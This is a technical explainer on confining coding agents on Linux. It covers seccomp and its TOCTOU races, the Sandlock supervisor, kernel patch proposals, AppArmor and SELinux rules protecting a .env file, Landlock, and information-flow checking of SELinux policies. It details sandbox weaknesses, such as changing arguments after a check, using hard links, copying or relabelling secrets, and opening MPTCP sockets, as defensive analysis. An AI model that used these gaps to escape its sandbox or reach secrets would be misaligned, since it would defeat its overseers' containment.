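This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) race. The monitor approved a string that the kernel never used. A benign program rarely changes an argument during a call, but a sandbox must also contain code that an attacker may have written.

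Garfinkel ran into the problem while rebuilding Janus, a sandbox whose kernel module paused each sensitive call and asked an ordinary process whether to allow it. The kernel copies registers as soon as a call begins, so other threads can't change arguments that are plain numbers. It copies a path or a network address from memory only just before using it, and until then any thread that shares the memory can change it. Janus's module therefore copied such arguments into the kernel before the check and made the kernel use that copy. The copying code took up about a quarter of the module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines.

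Other races remained, because threads share more than memory. For example, two threads can share a current directory, and if one changes it after Janus approves the other's request for `shadow`, the request then refers to a different file. Janus ultimately did not support multithreaded programs. Garfinkel's team also made mistakes unrelated to timing. Janus kept its own record of which descriptors were which kind of socket, and the record became inaccurate when a program copied one descriptor over another. Experienced Unix programmers had written that code, and nobody noticed the mistake for several years.

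Systrace, a later tool, had a design close to that of Janus and could also generate policies by watching a program run. Four years after Garfinkel's paper, Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) demonstrated race attacks on Systrace and two similar systems, GSWTK and CerbNG. In each case a program could gain privileges or escape the audit log. Commercial antivirus products also widely used system call wrappers. Edge (2007), in *Exploiting races in system call wrappers*, reported that well-behaved Linux software was not affected, but that some other free operating systems encouraged the use of such wrappers.

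Seccomp filters came five years later, and their design prevents the race. A BPF filter can't follow pointers, so it decides only on values that the kernel has already copied and will itself use. The kernel documentation gives preventing the race as the reason for this restriction. The restriction also means that a filter can't check paths, which are passed as pointers.

### Deciding after the kernel has copied the data

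Linux can check these arguments safely at LSM hooks, because the kernel reaches a hook only after it has copied the data. When the `connect` hook runs, the destination address is already in kernel memory. When the `file_open` hook runs, the kernel has also followed the path to a particular file, so later changes to the path string or its directories don't affect this call.

The main drawback is that an unprivileged process can use only one of the mechanisms at these hooks, Landlock, which offers a fixed set of rules. Landlock can permit connections to port 22 but has no rule for the destination host, so a developer without administrator rights can't use it to limit a program's connections to GitHub.

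### User notification, and what its manual warns against

Since Linux 5.0 a filter can hand a call to another process, the supervisor, by returning the user-notification verdict. The steps are these:

1. The kernel pauses the thread and puts a notification in a queue that the supervisor reads.
2. The notification contains the same record that the filter received, plus the thread's number and a unique identifier.
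3. The supervisor, which is an ordinary process with no restriction to classic BPF, can read the thread's memory to find the path or address.
4. It replies with an error or an invented result, or it does the work itself and reports the outcome. Since Linux 5.5 it can also tell the kernel to let the original call continue.

The last option brings back the race in the table above, since the kernel reads the arguments again when the call resumes. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* states that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call". Letting a call continue is safe only if something else would block a dangerous change to its arguments. For example, a container manager that supervises `mount` can perform some mounts itself, with its own higher privileges, and let harmless ones continue. If a program in the container swapped a harmless request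 for a dangerous one after the manager's check, the kernel would refuse it because the container lacks the privilege.

After every read of the thread's memory, the supervisor has to check with the kernel that the notification is still valid before using what it read. The thread may have died and another thread may now have its ID, or a signal may have interrupted the call and the program may have reused the memory.

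### Sandlock's division of work

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is a sandbox for coding agents that works within these limits and without administrator rights. It decides each question at the earliest point where a sound decision is possible. If a question can be settled before the command starts, such as which directories the command may write to, Sandlock turns the answer into a Landlock rule or a seccomp filter that the kernel enforces alone. It sends questions that depend on the details of a call to a supervisor through user notification. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide without a race, Sandlock refuses the operation.

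For connections, the supervisor avoids the race by using its own copy of the destination address. It duplicates the program's socket, reads the address once, checks that copy against the list of permitted addresses, and connects the duplicate using the same copy. The original call never continues, so the kernel doesn't read the address from the program's memory again. If a thread changes the address before the read, the supervisor checks the new address, and any later change has no effect. In the pull-request task, this is enough to permit GitHub and refuse other servers, but an address check can't block only pushes to main, because they go to GitHub too. Sandlock can also check the method and path of web requests.

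Landlock handles paths, so they never reach the supervisor's policy code. Starting a program is harder to handle, because a supervisor can't load a program in another process's place and has to let the original call continue. Before it does, Sandlock uses the interface that debuggers use to freeze every process and thread that could change the arguments. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the call. Wang and Zheng still treat the arguments only as a hint, because code can run `curl` under another name or contain its own version.

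The hint can help the supervisor detect when a task enters a new phase. For example, when the supervisor receives the call that starts the test runner, it can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. A supervisor can keep a record of earlier calls, so it can enforce an order of events that a seccomp filter can't. It can also collect file changes in a separate layer and apply or discard them when the command ends, so it could hold back edits until the tests pass.

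Starting a command in Sandlock takes about 5 milliseconds longer than starting it unprotected. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests a second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside, but that test used the default static rules, which involve the supervisor very little. In a test that sent short messages back and forth through the supervisor, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, a negligible increase compared with the time a language model call takes. All ten checks of whether the rules take effect passed, but they covered simple cases, such as reading a forbidden file. None tried to change an argument during a check, so the claim that Sandlock is free of races rests on its design rather than on these tests.

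That part of the design was new when the paper appeared. In *[RFC PATCH 0/3] seccomp* (2026), sent to the kernel's mailing list on 3 May, Wang wrote that Sandlock had to run with privileges or accept the race, because it let approved calls continue. By 23 June Wang was calling the freezing an ugly and slow workaround.

### Proposals to change the kernel

Wang would rather have the kernel solve this and has proposed several designs. In the first, the kernel would copy the arguments when the supervisor makes its decision, and the resumed call would read the copy. That required changes in several parts of the kernel unrelated to seccomp, and a reviewer objected. The second, *[RFC PATCH v2 0/3] seccomp*, would let the supervisor describe a substitute call for the kernel to perform, but covered only `openat`, `bind` and `write`. The kernel developer Andy Lutomirski replied that few system calls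 can take their data from kernel memory, so wider coverage might need many new entry points. Lutomirski suggested placing the arguments in memory that the supervisor controls and the program can only read.

The fourth version, *[PATCH v4 3/6] seccomp*, takes up that idea. The kernel adds a sealed region to the program's memory and resumes the call with its pointers redirected there. In June, Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, doubted whether user notification should be relied on for security at all, because it has many corner cases. Wang posted a seventh version, *[PATCH v7 0/8] seccomp*, on 24 July 2026. The kernel documentation as of 9 November 2026 describes no such feature. It does describe a newer option that restarts interrupted notifications, but says this does not "provide an argument snapshot or prevent TOCTOU".

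Another group of proposals would replace classic BPF with eBPF. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, this would give filters, among other things, storage that lasts from one call to the next and access to more of the kernel's data. The slides trace the attempts back to a patch by Sargun Dhillon in February 2018. Corbet (2021), in *eBPF seccomp() filters*, reported a new attempt by YiFei Zhu and noted that security concerns had stopped the earlier ones. Any process can install a seccomp filter, so the change would let untrusted programs load code written in a much richer language into the kernel. The same worry influenced io_uring, where Axboe chose classic BPF because containers often restrict eBPF.

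More modest plans would keep the existing filter language and give filters more data. Cook's 2020 slides, *seccomp feature development*, proposed handling only calls such as `openat2` and `clone3` that pass a structure along with its size. Sarai's 2024 proposal, *seccomp and pointers*, would append the kernel's copy of that structure to the record that filters read. None of this has reached users. The seccomp changes for Linux 7.1, in Cook's *[GIT PULL] seccomp update for v7.1-rc1* (2026), consisted of one correction to a self-test, and the November documentation still describes classic BPF filters with six raw arguments.

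Even if Linux adopts the sealed copy, a supervisor that approves files by path will still have a problem that Janus had. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another path. If a program replaces one between the check and the use, the same path string leads to a different file. Garfinkel describes three attempts to prevent this by restricting what programs could do with links. The first did not cover links that already existed, the second did not cover the renaming of directories, and the third did not cover links in the middle of a path. Sandlock leaves file access to Landlock, which checks the file the kernel actually found.

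## Rules that name files by path and rules that name them by label

When the kernel reaches an LSM hook, it has already found the file a program requested, but a policy still needs a way to identify that file. AppArmor uses the file's path, and SELinux uses its label. This choice matters a lot for `.env`, because a file can have several names and a name can later refer to a different file.

### An AppArmor profile for the agent

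Suppose the runtime starts all of the agent's commands through a small launcher, `/usr/local/bin/agent-run`, and the repository is `/home/dev/app`. This AppArmor profile lets the agent work in the repository but not touch any file named `.env`:

```
1  profile agent /usr/local/bin/agent-run {
2    include <abstractions/base>
3    /usr/** mrix,
4    /home/dev/app/ r,
5    /home/dev/app/** rwkix,
6    deny /home/dev/app/{,**/}.env mrwklx,
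7  }
```

Line 1 names the profile and gives the path of the program it applies to. When an unconfined process executes that path, the kernel applies the profile to that process. Line 2 includes standard rules that nearly every program needs, such as those allowing access to the C library.

Line 3 lets the agent load installed programs into memory as code (`m`), read them (`r`) and execute them under the same profile (`ix`), so the shell, Git and the test runner all stay confined. Line 4 lets the agent list the repository, and line 5 lets it read, write, lock and execute anything beneath the repository, since `**` matches any number of directory levels.

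Line 6 makes the exception for `.env` files. The braces mean "nothing, or any directories", so the rule covers the top of the repository and every subdirectory. The `deny` overrides line 5 regardless of their order in the profile. The kernel refuses any file access that no line allows, so a working profile would also need lines for temporary files and Git's settings, and others for the network.

### The same policy in SELinux

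In SELinux every process has a domain, and every file has a type, which is part of the label that the kernel stores with the file's inode. The rules mention only domains and types:

```
1  type agent_t; type agent_exec_t; type agent_repo_t; type agent_secret_t;
2  allow unconfined_t agent_exec_t:file { getattr open read execute map };
3  allow unconfined_t agent_t:process transition;
4  allow agent_t agent_exec_t:file { entrypoint read execute map };
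5  type_transition unconfined_t agent_exec_t:process agent_t;
6  allow agent_t agent_repo_t:dir { getattr open read search write
                                    add_name remove_name create };
7  allow agent_t agent_repo_t:file { getattr open read write create
                                     rename unlink lock };
8  type_transition unconfined_t agent_repo_t:file agent_secret_t ".env";
```

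Line 1 declares a domain for the agent and types for the launcher, the repository's files and the secret. Fedora, for example, runs a user's ordinary programs in the `unconfined_t` domain.

Entering the agent's domain requires three permissions. The developer's programs may execute the launcher (line 2) and change into `agent_t` (line 3), and the launcher is a permitted way into that domain (line 4). Line 5 makes the change automatic when one of those programs runs the launcher. Lines 6 and 7 let the agent work on the repository's directories and files. No line gives `agent_t` access to `agent_secret_t`, so the kernel denies that access.

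A new file normally takes the type of the directory it is in, so a source file the agent creates gets the type `agent_repo_t` without a further rule. Line 8 makes an exception for files that the developer's programs create under the exact name `.env`.

Files that already exist need labels too. The administrator lists path patterns in a separate file, and a tool called `restorecon` writes the matching labels to the disk:

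```
/usr/local/bin/agent-run    --  system_u:object_r:agent_exec_t:s0
/home/dev/app(/.*)?             system_u:object_r:agent_repo_t:s0
/home/dev/app/(.*/)?\.env   --  system_u:object_r:agent_secret_t:s0
```

SELinux also depends on paths, but only when files are labelled. The kernel does not check the path patterns when a program opens a file.

Both policies confine the agent only if it starts through the launcher. A copy of the launcher in the developer's home directory has a different path and type, so an agent started from it would run unconfined. A runtime that uses seccomp should enter the profile or domain before it installs the filter. The filter requires the process to give up the ability to gain privileges, and Salaün notes that this also blocks changes of profile or domain that would raise a program's privileges.

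### Five cases that separate the two

Under both policies, the agent cannot read, rename or link `.env`. The hard cases arise when the developer's own unconfined programs change something around it.

| What happens outside the sandbox | AppArmor profile | SELinux rules |
|---|---|---|
| A backup script makes a hard link to `.env`, so the same inode is also `config/dev.txt` | The agent can read the secret under the new name | Refused, because the inode has the same label |
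| The developer renames `app` to `old` and puts another project at `/home/dev/app` | The agent loses the old project and can write to the new one | The agent keeps the old project and cannot write to the new one |
| A bind mount makes the repository appear at `/srv/work` as well | Refused there, unless another line of the profile allows `/srv` | Same decisions as at the original path |
| An editor saves `.env` by writing a temporary file and renaming it over the old one | Refused, because the name is the same | The agent can read the new file, which has the repository's type |
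| The developer copies `.env` to `notes.txt` | The agent can read the copy | The agent can read the copy |

Directory renames are also a risk inside the repository. Line 6 of the AppArmor profile matches any `.env` below the top directory. If that line instead gave the full path of a `.env` in `packages/api`, the agent could accidentally expose the file by renaming `packages/api` during a refactoring, because AppArmor checks the old and new names of the directory but not the names of the files in it.

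Line 8 of the SELinux rules does not help in the fourth case, because the kernel applies it when a program creates a file, and the editor created this one under a temporary name. Some editors avoid the problem by copying the old file's label to the new file, and running `restorecon` again also fixes the label. Otherwise, an ordinary edit leaves the agent able to read the password.

The copy defeats both policies because the rules apply to a file's name or inode, and the secret is in its contents. Some copying tools can preserve the label (`cp -a` does), but a program that reads `.env` and writes the database password into `build/config.json` will not. The rules above don't follow data from one file to another, but analysts can examine a whole SELinux policy for routes by which data passes through several labels, and some research systems move labels along with data as programs run.

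### Objects or names

Supporters of SELinux and AppArmor argued for years over whether rules should name files by label or by path. Those who favoured labels held that security belongs to the object, since a password file is equally sensitive under any name. They argued that a policy based on names protects a file reliably only if the administrator knows every name the file has. Their standard examples are hard links and bind mounts, which can make the same file available at more than one path.

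Those who favoured paths replied that people and programs identify files by name. They argued that `.env` is secret because applications look for their passwords under that name, so any file that later takes the name should have the same protection. An administrator can read a path rule and see what it covers, and can write one for a file that doesn't exist yet. Labels also need a filesystem that can store them and someone to correct them when they are wrong.

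In the repository example, the path rule fails when someone adds a second name for the file, which is unusual for a file like `.env`, whereas the label rule fails after an ordinary save. In the rename case, the path rule gives the agent write access to somebody else's project, so the label rule is clearly better there. The path rule is easier to keep correct when an administrator wants to protect one well-known filename inside a directory that programs constantly rewrite. An administrator who wants to confine the agent to a particular set of files will probably prefer labels.

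Chen, Li and Mao (2009), in *Analyzing and Comparing the Protection Quality of Security Enhanced Operating Systems*, thought that the argument over SELinux and AppArmor had become a war of rhetoric. They cite a debate between Cowan of Novell and Riek of Red Hat that covered usability, simplicity, and whether to use labels or pathnames, but did not examine in detail how much protection each system gave. Chen, Li and Mao measured the policies shipped with Linux distributions, because very few people change them.

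VulSAN collected the security policy, the ordinary file permissions and the list of running programs from a live server, and turned them into facts for a logic program. A set of rules described what an attacker could do after taking over each program. From the facts and rules, the tool built a graph of the attacker's possible positions, in which each step was a program to compromise, and extracted the minimal sets of programs whose compromise led to the attacker's goal. For example, if the goal is to install a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's control of the machine) and compromising `sshd` alone is enough, the path has length one.

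On Ubuntu 8.04 Server with neither SELinux nor AppArmor active, seven network services gave a remote attacker such a one-step path. The SELinux policy confined only one of them, the printing service `cupsd`, so it was only slightly better than no policy. AppArmor's policy left significantly fewer paths. But Fedora 8's SELinux policy gave tighter protection than Ubuntu's, and AppArmor on SUSE exposed different paths from AppArmor on Ubuntu. Most of the comparisons don't assume that one program is easier to break into than another, which makes them robust but leaves some pairs of systems unranked.

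These results reflect how many services the distributors had confined, so they are weak evidence for or against labels. They also predate AppArmor's entry into the main kernel in 2010, and SUSE, which shipped AppArmor at the time of the study, has since made SELinux the default for new installations. One finding still applies to coding agents. Neither system gave strong protection when a remote attacker left a malicious program on the machine for a user to run. Both confined only a list of known programs and let everything else run freely, and neither could distinguish files that came from an attacker from system files. A package that an agent downloads and runs poses the same problem, and a developer's own programs still run largely unconfined on a standard Fedora or Ubuntu desktop.

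### Landlock: rules attached to an open directory

Landlock changes who writes the policy as well as how it names files. Salaün argues that administrators write unnecessarily broad policies because they work apart from any actual run of the program. A program that restricts itself can fit its policy to the current run. An agent's runtime, for instance, can write a rule for the repository the user just opened, while an AppArmor profile written in advance would have to allow every directory where a repository might be.

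The runtime builds its policy in a few steps:

1. It creates a ruleset and lists the actions that the ruleset handles, such as reading, writing and creating files. Within these, the kernel will refuse whatever no rule allows. With few exceptions, Landlock leaves all other actions alone.
2. It opens a directory, for example `/home/dev/app`, and adds a rule that allows certain actions on everything beneath that open descriptor. It does the same for `/usr` and any other directory.
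3. It gives up the ability to gain privileges and applies the ruleset to itself before it starts any command.

The path matters only in the second step. After that the kernel holds a reference to the directory itself, so if the developer renames `app` to `old` while the agent is running, the rule still applies to the renamed directory and doesn't cover a new project at `/home/dev/app`. A bind mount doesn't change this, because the kernel still reaches the same directory when it walks up from the file. The rule also covers files created in the directory later. But if the developer deletes the directory and clones the repository again, the new directory is a different object and the running agent can't use it.

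Landlock treats hard links more like AppArmor does. To check an access, the kernel walks from the file up through its parent directories and collects the rules it meets. If the developer has made a hard link inside the repository to a secret stored elsewhere, the agent can open the secret through that link. The sandboxed process can't create such a link, because Landlock forbids moving or linking a file to a place where the process would have more access to it than before. Landlock also forbids moves between directories unless a rule allows them, so the runtime has to grant that right on the repository, or the agent will have trouble with ordinary refactoring.

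Overlay filesystems, which containers often use to present several directories as one, are an exception to the rule about mounts. Salaün warns that a rule on an underlying directory has no effect on the merged one, and vice versa. A runtime that works on an overlay therefore has to open the merged directory where the agent's commands will run.

### How rules add up and rulesets intersect

Within one ruleset, rules only add access. If one rule allows reading `/home/dev` and another allows writing to `/home/dev/app`, the agent can do both in the repository. A process that applies a further ruleset adds a layer, and every layer has to agree. For an action *a* on a file *f*:

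$$\mathrm{allowed}(a,f) \iff \forall L \in \mathcal{L}_a\ \exists r \in L:\ r \text{ lies on the path to } f \wedge a \in \mathrm{rights}(r)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the set of layers that handle *a*. Suppose the runtime allows writes anywhere in the repository, and the test runner then applies its own ruleset that allows writes only in `build/` and in `~/.cache`. The tests can write to `build/` and nowhere else, because the runtime's layer never allowed `~/.cache`.

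It is reasonable for rules within a layer to add access, because one trusted author wrote them all. Layers come from different programs that need not trust each other, so a later layer can only remove access. A process can have at most 16 layers, and tools that sandbox themselves inside other sandboxes could conceivably reach that limit.

This design makes the secret property hard to enforce. Landlock has no equivalent of AppArmor's `deny` line, so a runtime that allows reading the repository also allows reading the `.env` in it. The runtime could instead grant access to every other file and subdirectory individually, but then the agent could not create ordinary files at the top of the repository and work with them. A second layer does not help, because it too can only list what it allows. Salaün recommends attaching rights as far down the directory tree as possible and keeping directories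 with different needs separate. The simplest fix is to store the secrets outside the repository.

### The current rights

The October 2026 guide lists these restrictions:

| Kind | What the kernel can refuse | How a rule makes an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Opening files to read or write, executing, truncating, creating, removing, moving between directories, device commands, connecting to local sockets by path | By directory or file |
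| Network | Binding to a port, and connecting or sending to one, for TCP and UDP | By port number |
| Scopes | Signals, and connections to local sockets without a path, that reach outside the sandbox | No exceptions |
| Capabilities | Using one of the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority | By capability |
| Namespaces | Creating or entering a private view of a resource such as the network or the mounted filesystems | By type of namespace |

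Whatever the ruleset, Landlock also lets a sandboxed process use the debugging interface only on processes in its own sandbox or one nested inside it. A command that the agent runs therefore can't attach to the developer's web server and read the passwords in its memory.

Landlock's newest rights cover capabilities and namespaces. Any user can normally create a user namespace, and the process then has every capability inside it, which lets it reach kernel code that only root could otherwise use. *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, the cover letter for these two rights, notes that the kernel makes no capability check when a process creates a user namespace. A capability rule alone would therefore not prevent this, and the guide recommends handling both rights. The namespace right also closes a gap in seccomp by covering `clone3`, whose options a seccomp filter can't read.

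Landlock can keep an agent from changing the contents of files outside the repository, but it cannot yet restrict changes to their permissions, owner, timestamps or extended attributes. For example, the agent can't write to the developer's private key file, but it can use `chmod` to make the file readable to other users of the machine if the ordinary Unix rules permit it.

### A right defined by its effect

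Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v1] landlock*, proposed a threat model for Landlock on 7 July. In this model, the adversary is a sandboxed process that tries to do something its own policy should deny, and a security bug is any case where it succeeds.

A Landlock right is meant to cover an operation's effect, whatever system call or other route produces it. For example, a sandbox that forbids signals to outside processes has to stop both a direct `kill` and a signal that the process arranges for the kernel to deliver later on its behalf. If the kernel misses one of these routes, that is a security bug in Landlock, and the user doesn't have to know about the route in advance. Seccomp rules have no such guarantee, because their author has to list the calls.

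io_uring shows the practical difference. Its requests bypass seccomp filters, but Landlock still applies to them, because an io_uring instance keeps the credentials of the process that created it, including its Landlock restrictions. According to Salaün, people had repeatedly reported this arrangement as a way round Landlock, and such mistaken reports were one reason for writing the document. An instance created before the process restricted itself is not covered, just like a file descriptor opened earlier.

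Under the proposal, enforcing less than a right specifies is a security bug, and enforcing more is a compatibility bug. The TCP rights once also blocked some other protocols, such as MPTCP, which spreads one connection over several network paths, until the developers loosened the check. The TCP rights no longer apply to MPTCP, even though it uses TCP internally. A runtime that limits the agent to TCP port 22 therefore also needs a seccomp filter that refuses other kinds of socket, or the agent can still connect through them.

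Landlock's model also does not cover isolation between threads of one process, since they share memory, or error codes that may reveal that a forbidden file exists. If the policy lets the agent connect to a local service with more authority, the service is responsible for what it then does for the agent. Salaün calls Landlock the access-control layer of a sandbox and leaves the rest, such as dropping privileges, to the program that sets up the sandbox.

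The kernel developer Jann Horn asked for practical advice on building a sandbox, including which system calls are safe to allow because Landlock covers what they can reach. Salaün agreed that such advice was more important but wanted it in the user guide. He also doubted that anyone could keep a list of safe calls complete across kernel versions and processor types. The threat model itself was for kernel developers, security researchers and "especially" AI agents, which by then were reporting vulnerabilities in Landlock. Günther Noack, another Landlock developer, replied on 27 July that the agents behind most of those reports had understood the rules correctly and made mistakes only in corner cases like io_uring. Noack found the threat model's division into security bugs, compatibility bugs and limitations very useful, but wanted to cut much of the text because existing documents already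 covered it.

The threat model was not in the next kernel release, Linux 7.3. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, listed the changes for that release on 20 August without it, and the kernel's pr-tracker-bot recorded their merge a day later. The user guide dated October still links to the security document by its old title, which the patch would have replaced, so the threat model had probably not been merged by then either. The Linux 7.2 version of that document, Salaün's *Landlock LSM* (2026), already says that rules should control access to kernel objects and leave system-call filtering to seccomp. The detailed account of what counts as a bug is still the maintainer's proposal.

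## Proving what a SELinux policy allows data to reach

SELinux rules can stop a coding agent from opening `.env`, but another program that is allowed to open the file could copy the password to a place the agent can read. Whether this is possible depends on the whole policy, which an administrator can analyze before the agent starts. The result covers every run the policy permits, while a monitor observes only one run.

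### The access matrix and the safety question

A table like Anderson's list of authorised references is called an access matrix. Its rows are subjects (usually processes), its columns are objects (files or other processes), and its cells hold rights such as read, write or own.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied what happens when programs can change the matrix, as they do when a user shares a file. In their model, a system has a fixed list of commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present and then makes a fixed series of changes. It can add or delete a right, and create or destroy a subject or object. A command for sharing a file might look like this:

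```
share_read(giver, receiver, file):
    if the giver has "own" for the file
    then add "read" to the receiver's cell for the file
```

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not hold it before. A starting matrix $Q_0$ is unsafe for a right *r* if

$$\exists Q\ \exists c:\ Q_0 \vdash^{*} Q\ \wedge\ c \text{ adds } r \text{ to a cell of } Q \text{ that lacks it}$$

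where *c* is a command and $Q_0 \vdash^{*} Q$ means that some sequence of commands turns $Q_0$ into $Q$. An owner can always share a file, so the answer would nearly always be "unsafe". Harrison and colleagues therefore advise deleting the owner and any other trusted subjects from the matrix first, to find out whether the remaining subjects can spread the right without them.

They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system, because the commands are powerful enough to imitate a Turing machine. This is a simple abstract computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Here is a matrix that stores a tape with the symbols W, X, Y and Z, while the machine is in state *q* and reading the X:

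| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | W | own | | |
| **s2** | | X, q | own | |
| **s3** | | | Y | own |
| **s4** | | | | Z, end |

Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the subject to its right, which keeps the squares in order. The symbol on a square is a right that its subject has over itself. The machine's state is also a right, held in the same way by the subject for the current square. Suppose the machine's instructions tell it to replace X with Y in state *q*, move left and go into state *p*. The matching command checks that X and *q* are in the same cell, deletes them, adds Y there and gives the subject to the left the right *p* over itself. When the machine moves past the last square, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm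 can predict for every Turing machine whether it will.

The question can be answered under certain restrictions, such as letting each command make only one change. A command then can't both create an object and grant rights to it, so creating many objects doesn't help to spread a right. Harrison and colleagues also argued that deletions are unnecessary, since commands test only for rights that are present. The shortest leak then has a maximum length, so an algorithm can try every sequence of commands up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the argument about deletions. Under the definition above, deleting a right with one command and granting it again with another counts as a leak.

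Few real systems fit this restriction. Creating a file on Unix, for example, takes two changes, because the system must also record the file's owner. Forbidding the creation of subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, but answering it is then as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Forbidding only deletion does not make it decidable, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides. A particular design can still be easy to analyse. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes a system from the same year, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, whose security can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

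### Why a fixed SELinux policy is easier to analyse

SELinux attaches rights to types, and an ordinary process can't add a type or a rule. The agent can create thousands of files, but each gets a type that the policy already defines, so the matrix of types doesn't grow. The Turing machine above can't extend its tape under a fixed policy, because each extension needs a new subject with its own rights.

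If a domain may load a new policy, an analyst has to assume that the domain can reach everything, because it can replace the policy being analyzed. A domain that may change a file's type can move the file's contents from one type to another, so the analyst has to count relabeling as a data flow too.

With a fixed policy, one lookup shows whether `agent_t` can ever read a file of type `agent_secret_t`. An administrator can forbid this access with a `neverallow` rule, and the policy build then fails if any `allow` rule contradicts it. But the rule covers only direct access, so it doesn't detect data that reaches the agent through another program.

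To find those routes, an analyst turns the policy into a graph. Ceragioli, Galletta and colleagues (2022), in *IFCIL*, describe the construction they use for CIL, an intermediate language for SELinux policies. Each type becomes a node. If a domain may write to a type, an arrow runs from the domain to the type, and if it may read from the type, an arrow runs the other way. A separate file gives the direction in which each kind of operation moves data. Leaving out the files and sockets in between gives a smaller graph of domains only:

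$$A \to B \iff \exists o:\ A \text{ may write } o \wedge B \text{ may read } o$$

### Five types and a path to the network

Suppose the project's tests need the database password. The administrator gives the test runner its own domain, `test_t`, which may read `.env`, and lets it write reports that the agent can use to find out why a test failed. Leaving out the rules for starting programs and simplifying those for the network, the policy contains:

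```
1  allow test_t  agent_secret_t:file { open read };
2  allow test_t  report_t:file { create open write };
3  allow agent_t report_t:file { open read };
4  allow agent_t net_t:tcp_socket { read write };
```

Each rule looks harmless because the test runner can read the password but has no network access, and the agent has network access but can't open `.env`. A `neverallow` rule against the test runner using the network or the agent opening `.env` would pass. But a failing database test often prints the address it tried to connect to, and that address may include the password.

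The set of types that data from `.env` can reach is easy to compute. Start with the secret's type and keep adding every type at the end of an arrow from a type already in the set:

$$R_0 = \{\texttt{agent\_secret\_t}\}, \qquad R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{v : \exists u \in R_k,\ u \to v\}$$

| Round | Type added | Rule responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `agent_secret_t` | |
| 1 | `test_t` | 1 |
| 2 | `report_t` | 2 |
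| 3 | `agent_t` | 3 |
| 4 | `net_t` | 4 |

The calculation stops when a round adds nothing, which takes at most as many rounds as there are types. Here the set includes the network type, `net_t`, so the policy permits a leak. If it didn't, no sequence of the operations in the graph could carry the password to the network.

Ceragioli and colleagues show the same problem in a policy for OpenWrt, a version of Linux for routers. One of its `neverallow` rules forbids types not on a list from reading certain sensitive devices. They add a type to the list and let it write to a file that an untrusted program can read, and the policy still passes the check.

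Removing any of the four rules breaks the path, but each removal costs something. Without rule 3, for instance, the agent can't find out why a test failed. The administrator could instead add a small program that removes passwords from the reports, with its own domain, `redact_t`, and a new type for the cleaned copies. These rules replace rule 3:

```
allow redact_t report_t:file { open read };
allow redact_t clean_t:file { create open write };
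allow agent_t  clean_t:file { open read };
```

The reachable set still contains `net_t`, because the cleaned report came from data that included the password. The goal "no path from the secret to the network" is therefore too strict. The administrator wants every such path to pass through `redact_t`, the one program with authority to declassify, meaning to lift the restriction on where data may go. In the notation of Ceragioli and colleagues, the goal is:

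```
agent_secret_t +> net_t : agent_secret_t +> redact_t +> net_t
```

The sign `+>` stands for a flow in one or more steps, and the colon means that every path matching the left side must also match the right side. To test this goal, we can delete `redact_t` from the graph and recompute the reachable set. The set then contains only `agent_secret_t`, `test_t` and `report_t`, so every path to the network goes through the redacting program. If somebody later restores the old rule 3 to debug a test, this check fails and identifies the path.

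### Analyses of real policies

In *Analyzing Integrity Protection in the SELinux Example Policy*, Jaeger, Sailer and Zhang (2003) examined the reverse problem of whether untrusted programs can influence trusted ones. They analyzed the sample policy for Linux 2.4.19, which administrators were meant to adapt. It had more than 50,000 statements and over 700 subject types and groups of types.

Jaeger and colleagues' tool, Gokyo, sorted the types into trusted and untrusted groups and looked for anything that an untrusted type could write and a trusted type could read. The researchers found too many of these conflicts to consider at once, so they worked through them in small groups. For example, the startup scripts read system settings that the program for adding user accounts can write, and the researchers decided to trust that program. In another case they removed the mouse driver `gpm` from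 the system, and in others they required the trusted program to check its input.

Gokyo also suggested how to resolve each conflict, but its suggestion matched the final decision in only 14 of the 26 entries that Jaeger and colleagues list. Much of the work therefore required judging what each program was for. They ended up with a trusted group of 30 types, but had not yet verified that the trusted programs checked their input.

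Indirect paths of this kind are easy to create by accident. In *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer give the example of an untrusted user's process that can change the settings of `sshd`, the remote login service, through a scheduled script.

In 2005, Guttman and colleagues published a method for verifying goals like the one for `redact_t`. As Ceragioli and colleagues describe it, the method models the policy as a system that moves between states. A model checker, a program that exhaustively searches the system for violations, then verifies that every flow between two chosen types, roles or users passes through a third.

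IFCIL also uses a model checker and lets administrators write goals in the policy itself, as comments that the ordinary compiler ignores. Ceragioli and colleagues tried it on three policies. Verifying 16 goals on the OpenWrt policy, which has 45,702 lines and 590 types, took 129 seconds, and two smaller template policies took less than three seconds each. Some goals failed. In one template, data could flow from files recovered after a disk error to a type connected with the system's own security. The researchers could not tell whether this was a real weakness, because that depended on what the policy's writers had intended. *Specifying and Verifying Information Flow Control in SELinux Configurations* (Ceragioli and Galletta, 2024) reports a later evaluation on ten real policies.

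Researchers had to work out what a CIL policy means before they could prove anything about it. The manual and the compiler sometimes differed on which type a name referred to, and the CIL developers accepted that some of these differences were compiler bugs. The OpenWrt policy contained groups of types defined in terms of themselves, and the compiler reported no error. A proof about the policy as its author reads it may therefore not apply to the policy that the kernel loads.

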